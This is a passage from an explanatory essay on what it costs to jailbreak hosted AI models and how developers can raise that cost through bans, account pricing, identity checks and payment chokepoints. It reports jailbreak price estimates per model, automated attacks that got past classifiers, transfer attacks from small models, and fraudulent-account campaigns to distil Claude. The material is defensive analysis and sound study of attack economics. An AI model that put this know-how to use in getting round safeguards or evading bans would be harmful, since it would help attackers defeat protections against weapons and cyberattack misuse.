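The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent systems. Within a single model, testers needed much less time to find jailbreaks for topics other than biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In one public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much effort the developer had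 put into safeguards.

A more recent test found that jailbreaking a model for cyberattacks took a similar amount of effort. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that took the model many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

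### Pricing a jailbreak in dollars

Expert time is hard to compare across studies because one expert may be much faster than another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), written for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, replaced the expert with an automated procedure whose cost could be calculated.

Researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. In June and July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations on four leading models, along with 500 assembled by an experienced tester. The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak in an area if it worked on at least 75% of that area's 72 requests.

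The price is roughly

cost = price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

Five factors determine it:

- The price per attempt is what the developer charges for the tokens used.
- The number of combinations tried depends on how common working ones are. If one in 50 works, the attacker tries 50 on average.
- The calculation raises the price if the working combinations closely resemble each other. Ten versions of one idea reveal fewer weaknesses than ten different ideas.
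- The attacker wants a jailbreak that works reliably, not one that got lucky. Telling a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time takes about 103 attempts.
- A sensible attacker tries each combination on eight requests first, and runs the longer test only if it works on at least half of them.

Suppose each attempt costs ten cents, one combination in 50 works, and one in ten passes the short test. The short test takes 8 attempts and the rest of the full test takes 95, so the average combination takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts. The attacker then spends 50 × 17.5 × $0.10 = $87.50, compared with $515 if they ran the full test on every combination. If the adjustment for similar combinations doubled the price, the $87.50 would become $175.

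That adjustment is debatable, because an attacker who picks combinations at random will find a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones are alike. The adjustment makes more sense as a measure of how many separate weaknesses the developer would have to fix.

The results for the attacker who runs the short test first were:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyberattack |
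|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI also published a simpler figure, its total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, used this method to put Grok's price for cyberattacks as low as $24, compared with $206 in the table. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method, but the models ranked in the same order under all the settings Timm and colleagues used.

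An expert would pay much less. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the experienced tester's 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Someone with that tester's skill could expect to succeed against either model within two or three tries. An attacker with a stolen API key wouldn't pay for the attempts.

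The figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Attackers without them would spend more, because they would have to build similar tools or test combinations by hand. FAR.AI says the figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what one would sell for.

The biology column shows that a developer can make attacks harder in one area without making them harder in others. The experienced tester's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the previous version of Grok and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number was about the same or higher on Grok 4.5.

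#### What the $14,200 bound covers

Where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they could calculate only a minimum price for one. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, the chance of trying 1,000 at random and finding none that worked would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would have to try more than 333 on average to find one. The $14,200 minimum is the estimated cost of a search if three in 1,000 work.

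The true price could be just above $14,200, or there might be no working combination. The bound is the same in all twelve cases where the search failed, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder than Grok 4.5 on biology.

The bound also applies only to an attacker who searches in the same way. Timm and colleagues left out automated attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them at that scale would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

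Other testers did get past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing within a week of FAR.AI's announcement, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had made the model help with cyberattacks. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch. Some took only hours to develop. OpenAI patched the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, so they may not have worked on the released model. Still, a day of an expert's time costs far less than $14,200, so the bound is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would pay.

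### The cheapest attack sets the price

Most published tests report how often an attack succeeds, not what it costs. According to *Fair ASR* (2026), success depends strongly on the attacker's budget, yet many tests run each attack with its original search settings. One attack may therefore look better than another only because it had more tries.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures attacks by the computing operations they require, which puts very different attacks on the same scale. It counts how much computing an attacker needs on average to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests, with up to ten tries at each.

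One study tested three versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, the largest about 15 times the size of the smallest. One type of attack, which requires a lot of computing, took 20 times as many operations to jailbreak the largest model as the smallest (400 trillion versus 20 trillion). A much simpler attack took only 2.8 times as many (22.8 trillion versus 8.2 trillion). An attacker trying to minimize computing would choose the simpler attack against either model, so the increase in size raised the computing needed for a jailbreak by a factor of 2.8, not 20.

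Safety training can lower the price of some attacks. A version of Qwen3 with extra safety training was about 16% more expensive to jailbreak with the simple attack. But the expensive attack reached a 50% success rate on this version, which it had never done on the ordinary one. The extra training also protected some subjects better than others. Jailbreaking the model cost about five times as much for harassment as for cybercrime, perhaps because safety training data covers some subjects much more thoroughly.

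These models were all small, with at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and had no classifiers around them, so the results are weak evidence of what it costs to jailbreak a hosted model such as Fable 5. The expensive attack took at most about ten hours on one graphics chip to work through 200 requests. If the chip costs $1 an hour to rent, that is at most about five cents per request. A 20-fold increase from a fraction of a cent would deter almost nobody.

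Attackers can also do the part of the search that takes the most computing on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and the attacks then worked on 15% of requests to the much larger Qwen3-8B. More computing on the small model did not raise the success rate much. But an attacker who needs only a few answers might accept 15%, and the developer of the larger model could not detect the search.

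### Why a jailbreak gets cheaper with use

Postage would have charged a spammer for every message. A jailbreaker pays to find a jailbreak once, and copying it afterwards costs almost nothing. The price that FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute measured is therefore part of the fixed cost *F*, and the amount per use shrinks as the number of uses grows:

| Cost of finding the jailbreak | Per use, if used once | Per use, if used 1,000 times | Per use, if used 100,000 times |
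|---|---|---|---|
| $278 | $278 | 28 cents | 0.3 cents |
| $14,200 | $14,200 | $14.20 | 14 cents |

Making the jailbreak 51 times as expensive to find would stop many people who need only one answer. It would matter much less to a reseller who expects 100,000 uses, because it would add only 14 cents to each use. Similarly, 50 fraudsters who each contribute $284 can buy a $14,200 jailbreak that none of them could afford alone.

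A developer can make each use of a jailbreak cost the attacker money again by banning the accounts that use it or by patching it sooner. A $278 jailbreak that fails after 50 uses costs $5.56 per use.

The developer can also try to eliminate universal jailbreaks, even if narrow ones remain. An attacker with a universal jailbreak pays for one search and can then ask about anything in the area it covers. Without one, the attacker may have to search again for each new request. If each search takes $20 worth of time, 1,000 different requests cost $20,000. Searching then becomes a marginal cost, like postage, except that honest users don't pay it.

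A jailbreak that sometimes fails also costs the attacker slightly more per success. If it works 75% of the time and the attacker can try again, each success takes 1.33 attempts on average. At ten cents per attempt, the failures add about three cents to the cost of each success.

### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

The attacker also loses something on every use if the jailbreak makes the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. It is hard to grade instructions for making a weapon, so they used questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They made models refuse these harmless questions, for example by training them to, then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. They defined the jailbreak tax as

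tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

and counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a jailbreak reduces this to 60%, the tax is 25%.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely among the eight types of jailbreak tested. Some had almost no effect, while the worst cut accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, even though it got past refusals just as well. Larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones. These results were encouraging for defenders because they suggested that many apparently successful jailbreaks were worth little to the attacker.

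A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the tax shrinks in stronger models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's models, using questions about biology and other sciences. Many of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on academic attacks. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

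The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it was allowed to reason for as long as possible. One reason for the difference is that many of the jailbreaks disguised the question, and the stronger models were better at understanding it anyway.

The fraudster in the earlier example paid $1 per use, earned $2 on the average use and broke even after 2,000 uses. If earnings fall in proportion to accuracy, a tax of 7.7% raises the break-even point only to about 2,360 uses, while a tax of 33.1% raises it to about 5,900. With a tax of 50%, the fraudster never breaks even.

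Even the 7.7% probably overstates what an attacker would lose, because it is an average over 28 jailbreaks and an attacker would choose one of the better ones. The attacker also has to compare the jailbroken model with the available alternatives rather than with the same model at its best. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker could gain more from jailbreaking the stronger model than from using the weaker one freely.

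The tax may persist on harder tasks. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested knowledge. A preliminary test on a task with many steps, using a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, showed an average loss of 40%. Small losses can also add up when an attacker needs a long series of correct answers and can't check them. At 90% accuracy, the chance of getting ten answers all correct is 35%. A 7.7% tax lowers the accuracy to 83% and that chance to 16%.

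However, according to Penligent, the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.6 worked on long cybersecurity tasks and appeared to leave the model's performance intact. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks degrading performance when they argue that a model is safe. Their advice is more credible because it doesn't make their employer look good.

### When software does the searching

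Much of the cost of finding a jailbreak is skilled labor, and automated attacks replace some of that labor with computing. Zhu and colleagues tested one such attack on three models protected by Anthropic's classifiers. It got past the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. Tuning the attack to better evade the classifiers did not make the answers worse.

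A single run of the attack produced 135 variants. If a developer blocked the exact text of one, the attacker would still have many others and would not yet have to pay *F* again. To make the jailbreak useless, the developer would have to block whatever the variants have in common.

Developers can automate the search as well. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to keep searching after the release. At $1 an hour, that would cost about $700,000, nearly 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound. An attacker needs only one cheap jailbreak, so the developer has to find as many of them as it can. But when the developer finds and fixes a jailbreak first, no attacker can use it, which raises the price of a working attack for all attackers.

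Automated attacks learn by sending the model many requests that fail, which a careful human expert may not need to do. Suppose a search involves 100,000 blocked requests at a tenth of a cent each. If the attacker can send them all from one account, the search costs $100. If the developer bans each account after 100 blocked requests, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts, and the cost of the jailbreak depends mainly on the price of an account.

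## Making accounts costly to replace

A ban sets an attacker back by the money and effort needed to open another account. If that takes only an email address and a minute of typing, the attacker may hardly notice. Making accounts harder or more expensive to open makes each ban a bigger setback, but it also burdens honest people who sign up.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's fresh starts

Online communities faced this problem in the 1990s. A woman joined a chat group for people with eating disorders and won its sympathy with an invented story. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used game theory to work out the harm that such fresh starts do to everyone else.

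In the model, people meet in random pairs each round. If both partners behave honestly, each gains one point. If one cheats, the cheater gains two points and the victim loses one. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up the record of past behavior under each name.

In a repeated game, honesty is easy to sustain when players can't change their names. Players trust strangers and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, so a cheater gains one extra point now but loses more than that later. If new names are free, a cheater can take the extra point and return under a new name as a trusted stranger.

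Established members can prevent this only by treating newcomers badly, so that starting again costs as much as cheating earns. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. If a fraction *α* of the members leaves after each round and the same number joins, the smallest share of newcomers that established members must cheat is about

*q* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*))

If a tenth of the members leave each round, *q* is about 58%. The group then loses *α* ÷ (2 − *α*), or about 5%, of what it would gain from complete honesty. Newcomers bear the loss, though most of them have done nothing wrong.

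In a large group, somebody cheats, or makes a mistake that looks like cheating, in almost every round, so a rule of distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would leave them distrusted almost all the time. Friedman and Resnick proved that under these conditions no arrangement does significantly better than making newcomers accept worse terms at first. Some communities already did this. People who traded cards for the game Magic over the internet expected the partner without a reputation to mail their card first.

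An entry fee for each name also works, and it lets members trust newcomers from the start. But the fee has to be high enough to deter the richest cheat. Suppose a dollar matters 100 times as much to a poor member as to a rich one. A fee that cancels the rich member's one-point gain from cheating then takes 100 points from the poor member. A poor newcomer who expects to gain only ten points from ten honest rounds will not join.

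### How email providers learned who was sending

Early blocklists recorded the internet addresses of computers that had sent spam, and mail servers refused messages from those addresses. Because botnets kept supplying new addresses, some defenders blocked whole ranges, which also cut off legitimate mail servers in the same range.

A domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, is a better thing to attach a reputation to, because an honest company keeps its domain for years. But the basic email protocol lets a sender put anyone's domain in the "From" line. Three standards address this:

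- SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which the receiving server can check against a key that the domain has published.
- DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

These checks let a mail provider connect each message to a domain and its track record. They don't show that the sender is honest, since a spammer can register a domain and authenticate every message from it.

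*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail used such records. A domain's score was roughly the percentage of its past mail that was not spam, based on Gmail's filters and users' reports. According to *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), mail from domains that scored below about 5% went to the spam folder, and mail from domains above about 80% went to the inbox. Only mail from domains in between needed a filter that examined the message itself. Even then, Gmail could authenticate about 40% of spam, so many spammers were sending from domains whose scores it could lower.

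Spammers responded by using free webmail accounts, because mail from them passes authentication and comes from a reputable domain. *The War Against Spam*, by Google's Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, reported that spammers opened these accounts by the thousand. By September 2008, 25% of all spam came from webmail accounts, according to figures from the security company MessageLabs cited in *Spammers Sidestep SMTP* (Seltzer, 2008).

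#### The rules for bulk senders

Email authentication was voluntary for years, and many domains didn't use it. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) examined the million most popular domains in 2017. Of those set up to receive mail, 53.8% had SPF but only 5.4% had DMARC. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 56.5% of a sample of 12 million domains.

Google then used its size to push senders to authenticate their mail. In 2022 it began to require some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail, and the number of unauthenticated messages that reached users fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo imposed stricter rules on bulk senders. Google applies them to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in a day.

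Bulk senders must use all three standards, make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail, and keep complaints down. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep their spam rate below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. As the rate rises, more of a sender's mail misses the inbox. A sender above 0.3% also cannot ask Google for help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that limit for seven consecutive days.

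Several of Google's rules for bulk senders make it harder to escape a bad record. Google adds up the mail from all of a domain's subdomains, so a sender can't stay under the 5,000-message threshold by splitting its mail between two of them. A sender that reaches the threshold once counts as a bulk sender permanently. Newer domains get less time to comply before Google enforces the rules, and Google expects senders to increase their volume gradually, which is a form of dues.

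The rules reduced unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65%, or 265 billion messages in 2024, according to Google figures reported in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or DMARC in the first sixty days of the year. These figures measure compliance better than they measure spam, because a legitimate newsletter that adds a signature lowers the number of unauthenticated messages without reducing spam.

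In November 2025 Gmail began to delay or reject more of the mail that broke Google's rules. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) notes that the requirements stayed the same.

Longer-term data suggest that a poor reputation has become a handicap for senders. Validity, a company that scores senders' reputations from 0 to 100, found that those with scores of 10 or below sent 60% of messages in 2012 and 25% in a later, undated count. Validity attributes the drop to mailbox providers blocking more mail from low-scoring senders. Spammers may also have caused some of the drop by moving to accounts with better reputations, as they did in 2008.

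### What a fake account costs

Webmail companies tried to stop bulk registration with CAPTCHAs, puzzles with distorted letters or pictures that people solve more easily than software. Spammers paid people to solve them. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that a service called Captchabot charged $1 for about 1,000 solutions, billed only for correct answers and claimed a success rate of at least 80%. The workers, in China, India and Eastern Europe, earned pennies an hour.

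*Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) argued that a CAPTCHA should be judged by the cost it imposes on attackers. It protects a website if a solution costs more than an attacker can earn from getting in. The researchers bought solutions from eight services, at prices from $1 to $20 per thousand, and took jobs as solvers to see the workers' side of the market.

How soon the provider closes an account matters as much as how much the account cost. At a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA and one CAPTCHA per account, a spammer who can send 100 emails from each account before losing it pays an extra $10 per million emails. Storm's pharmacy spam earned less than $4 in commission per million, so that extra cost would make it unprofitable. If each account lasts for 1,000 emails, the CAPTCHAs add only $1 per million, and the spam would still be profitable.

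Many attackers buy accounts ready-made. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, followed 27 sellers of fake Twitter accounts for ten months and bought more than 100,000 accounts from them at a median price of four cents. Each seller's software had left traces in the purchased accounts, such as patterns in the usernames and in how it filled in the registration form. The researchers searched Twitter's records for those traces and found several million more accounts. In active months, the 27 sellers registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

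Twitter disabled 95% of the accounts the researchers had identified. When the researchers ordered more immediately afterwards, about 90% arrived already suspended. The sellers rebuilt some of their stock within weeks, so a defender would have to keep buying accounts and updating its search, but 10,000 accounts cost only $400, at four cents each.

Companies also began asking for a phone number. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and examined another 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. A phone number was supposed to cost money, but sellers got numbers from free internet calling services and used short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. The market price of a verified account fell by 30% to 40%. The fall stopped when Google began penalising the phone companies whose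 numbers sellers abused most.

Attackers can also take over existing accounts. In a hypothetical example from F5's *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA*, an attacker tries a million leaked passwords on a website, paying about $1,000 in total to solve the CAPTCHAs. If 1.5% of the passwords work, the attacker gets 15,000 real accounts for about seven cents each. A defender that makes new accounts expensive therefore also has to protect existing ones.

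### Bans and the cost of using a jailbreak

When a jailbreak is free to copy, a ban may be the only thing that makes the attacker pay. If a replacement account costs *A* and the developer bans each account after *k* uses of the jailbreak, each use costs the attacker

*c* + *A* ÷ *k*

where *c* is the marginal cost of a use without bans. The table gives the extra cost, *A* ÷ *k*:

| Price of a replacement account | Ban after 10 uses | Ban after 100 uses | Ban after 1,000 uses |
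|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.04 cents | 0.004 cents |
| $5 | 50 cents | 5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| $50 | $5 | 50 cents | 5 cents |
| $500 | $50 | $5 | 50 cents |

The fraudster in the earlier examples paid $1 per use and earned $2, a margin of $1. This fraud becomes unprofitable if the developer bans each account within *A* ÷ $1 uses, which is five uses for a $5 account and 50 for a $50 account. If accounts cost four cents, the fraudster would still make 96 cents per use even if banned after every use. No price in the table would deter a ransomware crew that earns over $1,000 on the average attempt.

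A developer doesn't know which uses are jailbreaks, so it has to ban accounts based on flags from an imperfect classifier instead of counting jailbreaks up to *k*. The more requests honest users make, the more false flags they tend to get. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of honest requests, about the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their cheapest system. An honest programmer who makes 1,000 requests a month then has a 39% chance of at least one flag, so banning on the first flag would remove many honest heavy users. If the developer waits for three flags in a month, the programmer's chance of a ban falls to 1.4%.

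Waiting for a third flag also helps the attacker. If the classifier flags 5% of the uses of a jailbreak, an attacker gets 20 uses on average before the first flag and 60 before the third. With accounts at $50, the cost of bans falls from $2.50 per use to 83 cents, and the fraudster makes a small profit again. The calculation also assumes that honest users' flags are independent, which is optimistic. A security researcher who asks unusual questions all day will get far more flags than an average programmer, and even 1.4% a month is a lot of customers to ban by mistake.

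When accounts cost more, the developer can wait for more flags before banning one. At $500 per account, an attacker would still pay more than $8 per use if the developer waited for three flags. The developer can also ban accounts in groups. If it finds that one seller registered 1,000 accounts, it can close them all after a few have been misused, as Twitter did. Attackers then get far fewer uses from the average account.

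### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

The best measurements of fake accounts on a hosted model concern distillation rather than jailbreaks. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude and does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

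The average was about 670 exchanges per account, but some companies used each account more heavily than others. Moonshot collected 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic called hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account. The companies bought access from proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell them. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

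Anthropic found the accounts by looking for connections between them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Even a request that looks harmless on its own, such as one to act as an expert data analyst, looks suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

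Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programs, the routes that fraudsters used most. In a letter to two US senators that Reuters saw, it later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running a larger campaign, which collected more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

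This works out at about 1,150 exchanges per account, so the accounts in the later campaign lasted longer or were used more heavily than those in the earlier ones. The tighter checks may have blocked other, uncounted attempts, but they did not stop someone from assembling 25,000 accounts. If each one cost $10, they cost $250,000 in total, or less than a cent per exchange. To add ten cents to the cost of each exchange, Anthropic would have had to raise the price of an account to about $115, or ban each $10 account after 100 exchanges, in which case the same campaign would have needed 288,000 accounts.

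Copying a model is also easier to detect than most jailbreaking, because a copier needs millions of answers, and that volume of requests helps reveal the accounts involved. A criminal who needs 50 answers leaves much less evidence linking their accounts.

### Identity checks

An identity check raises *A* more than a CAPTCHA or a phone number does, because an attacker can't make more passports as easily as more email addresses. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic began asking some users for identification in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to a camera and may have to take a live selfie. The check usually takes less than five minutes. Anthropic uses it for certain capabilities and when it has concerns about an account.

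An ID check takes an honest user five minutes and requires giving up some privacy. An attacker who wants 1,000 accounts needs 1,000 documents and people whose faces match them, or forgeries good enough to pass. The check makes a banned account more expensive to replace only if the company keeps a record of the document and refuses it next time. When OpenAI introduced ID checks for organisations using its API in 2025, it limited reuse by letting each person's ID verify only one organisation every 90 days.

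A provider may verify a user's identity and still not learn what it needs to know. In June 2026 Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Its identity check accepted driving licences, which in most countries don't record the holder's nationality.

#### Privacy

Some users object to giving a passport to use a chatbot. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported worries about how companies might store and use the data. Anthropic's supplier, Persona Identities, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic looks at them only when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data. Users still have to trust both companies' security, and they can't change their faces if their selfies leak.

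Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to limit each person to one name without revealing who is behind it. In their illustration, the applicant writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper and signs the outside. An issuer checks that this person has never applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet, so the applicant has a certified name that the issuer has never seen. Encryption can do the same with electronic messages.

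An AI developer that accepted such names could ban a name and permanently keep out its owner without learning who the owner was. But the issuer would have to check everyone's real identity once. People could also sell their names to attackers. And because nobody gets a second name, a wrongful ban would be permanent unless the user won an appeal.

#### People without the right documents

Identity checks also keep out legitimate users who lack the right documents. Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries but rejects digital ones and temporary paper ones, which may be all that a refugee has. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company makes no exceptions to its process. This resembles the entry fee that shuts out poor members but has little effect on rich ones, because a state intelligence service can produce as many genuine passports as it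 likes.

A refundable deposit would exclude fewer people than a fee of the same size. Friedman and Resnick mention this option but prefer fees, because a deposit requires a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. An AI developer already makes that decision whenever it bans an account. If users deposited $100 and lost it only if they were banned, an attacker banned after 50 uses would pay $2 per use. An honest user who could otherwise earn 5% interest would give up $5 a year. Users without $100 to spare would still be excluded, and the developer would profit from wrongful bans, so someone independent would have to hear appeals.

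### Giving vetted users more

Developers can also use identity to loosen restrictions. In cybersecurity, Anthropic says, a criminal's request differs from a professional tester's in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Anthropic planned to block penetration testing and exploit writing on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Its restricted release of Mythos 5 followed the same principle. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program lets people who verify their identity do more security work than its models would otherwise allow.

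The blocking rule shows why vetting users makes sense. Suppose wrongly blocking a request to write an exploit costs a professional $10, and helping a criminal with one causes $100,000 of harm. The developer should block the request if the chance that it comes from a criminal is above about one in 10,000. If one such request in 1,000 from the general public is criminal, the developer should block them all. If vetting lowers that to one in 100,000, the developer should answer every such request from vetted users, even without a better classifier.

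Everyone outside the program is paying dues in Friedman and Resnick's sense, including hobbyists and small companies that may have good reasons to test their own systems but no easy way to prove it. Vetted access is also a more valuable target for fraudsters. They had used Anthropic's security research programs to set up accounts, and a program that unlocks more of a model gives them more reason to lie on the application. With $100,000 of harm at stake in each request, one impostor in a group of 1,000 could cancel the benefit of serving the rest.

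### Stolen accounts and single sessions

The more a good reputation is worth, the more attackers gain by stealing one. Simpson, writing on the blog of the email company MailChannels, called this the "Achilles Heel" of reputation systems, because spammers who hijack a legitimate server inherit its reputation. AI accounts have the same weakness. The extortionists who used a company's stolen API key for three weeks had no account of their own to lose, and a grey market sells access through other people's identities.

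For these attackers, *A* is the price of a stolen account, which may depend little on what an honest customer paid to open one. A developer can raise that price by requiring a second proof of identity at login and by limiting spending on each key. It can also warn customers when their usage changes suddenly. Banning the account outright would also punish the customer it was stolen from.

Cheap accounts also weaken limits on attempts. In the earlier example, a limit of 20 attempts cut an attacker's chance of success from 99% to 18%. An attacker with 25 accounts gets 500 attempts and a 99% chance again. At $5 an account, that costs $125. The Boko Haram units that Juelich's interviewees described used multiple accounts this way on a small scale.

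An attacker who needs only one session never has to replace an account. With a copied jailbreak that works the first time, they can ask one question from an ordinary account, read the answer and never log in again, so a ban the next day has no effect on them. The developer can affect this attacker only by limiting what a new account can do on its first day, for example by withholding the most dangerous capabilities until the user has passed an identity check. If the answer could help to build a biological weapon, a record of good behaviour should count for little, because a patient attacker can spend six months asking harmless questions first.

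## Cutting off the attacker's income

A ban can't hurt an attacker who has already read the answer, but that attacker may still have to turn the answer into money. If a defender can block that step, the attack stops paying even though no filter caught it. In the profit formula, this lowers *v*, the value of each success. Blocking works best at a chokepoint, a step that many attackers depend on and have few substitutes for.

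### Following spam to the bank

Levchenko and colleagues looked for a chokepoint in the spam business. They collected nearly a billion links, which led to 17.8 million web domains, though more than 13 million of these were junk that one botnet had inserted to clog blocklists. Their software visited enough domains to cover 98% of the links, recorded who had registered each name and who hosted each site, and grouped shops whose pages looked alike. They traced 69,002 domains selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software to only 45 sales programs, which ran the shops and paid spammers commission.

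To find out where the money went, the researchers had to try placing orders themselves. They attempted 120, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and the card issuer told them which bank had requested the money. Payments for 76 orders reached authorization, and only 13 banks had requested them.

For each step, the researchers then asked how many suppliers served most of the spam, what a replacement would cost, and how much revenue a seller would lose while looking for one.

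| Step | Largest supplier's share of the spam | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40%, a Russian registrar | Under $1 in bulk, from any of about 900 registrars |
| Web hosting | Just over 10%, a Romanian company | As little as $30 a month, from thousands of companies, or a hijacked computer |
| Card payments | Over 60%, a bank in Azerbaijan | Days or weeks of checks, at one of the few banks willing to take the business |

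Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. The calculation weights each program by how much spam advertised it and treats all of a program's shops as using the same bank. The test purchases contradicted that assumption only twice.

The Russian registrar also had a large market share, but it was a worse target than the banks because a spammer who lost a domain could register another within minutes. A bank that opens an account for a merchant has to refund the customers if the merchant disappears, so it checks applicants first. Even middlemen who specialized in risky merchants quoted at least five days to set up an account. Over the next four months, many of the programs changed banks, but the researchers came across only one bank they had not already seen.

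"Click Trajectories", a 2011 study of spam, proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. A few test purchases would update the list of those banks faster than a seller could open new accounts. American card issuers had already blocked some payments to gambling sites in this way.

### What happened when card networks closed accounts

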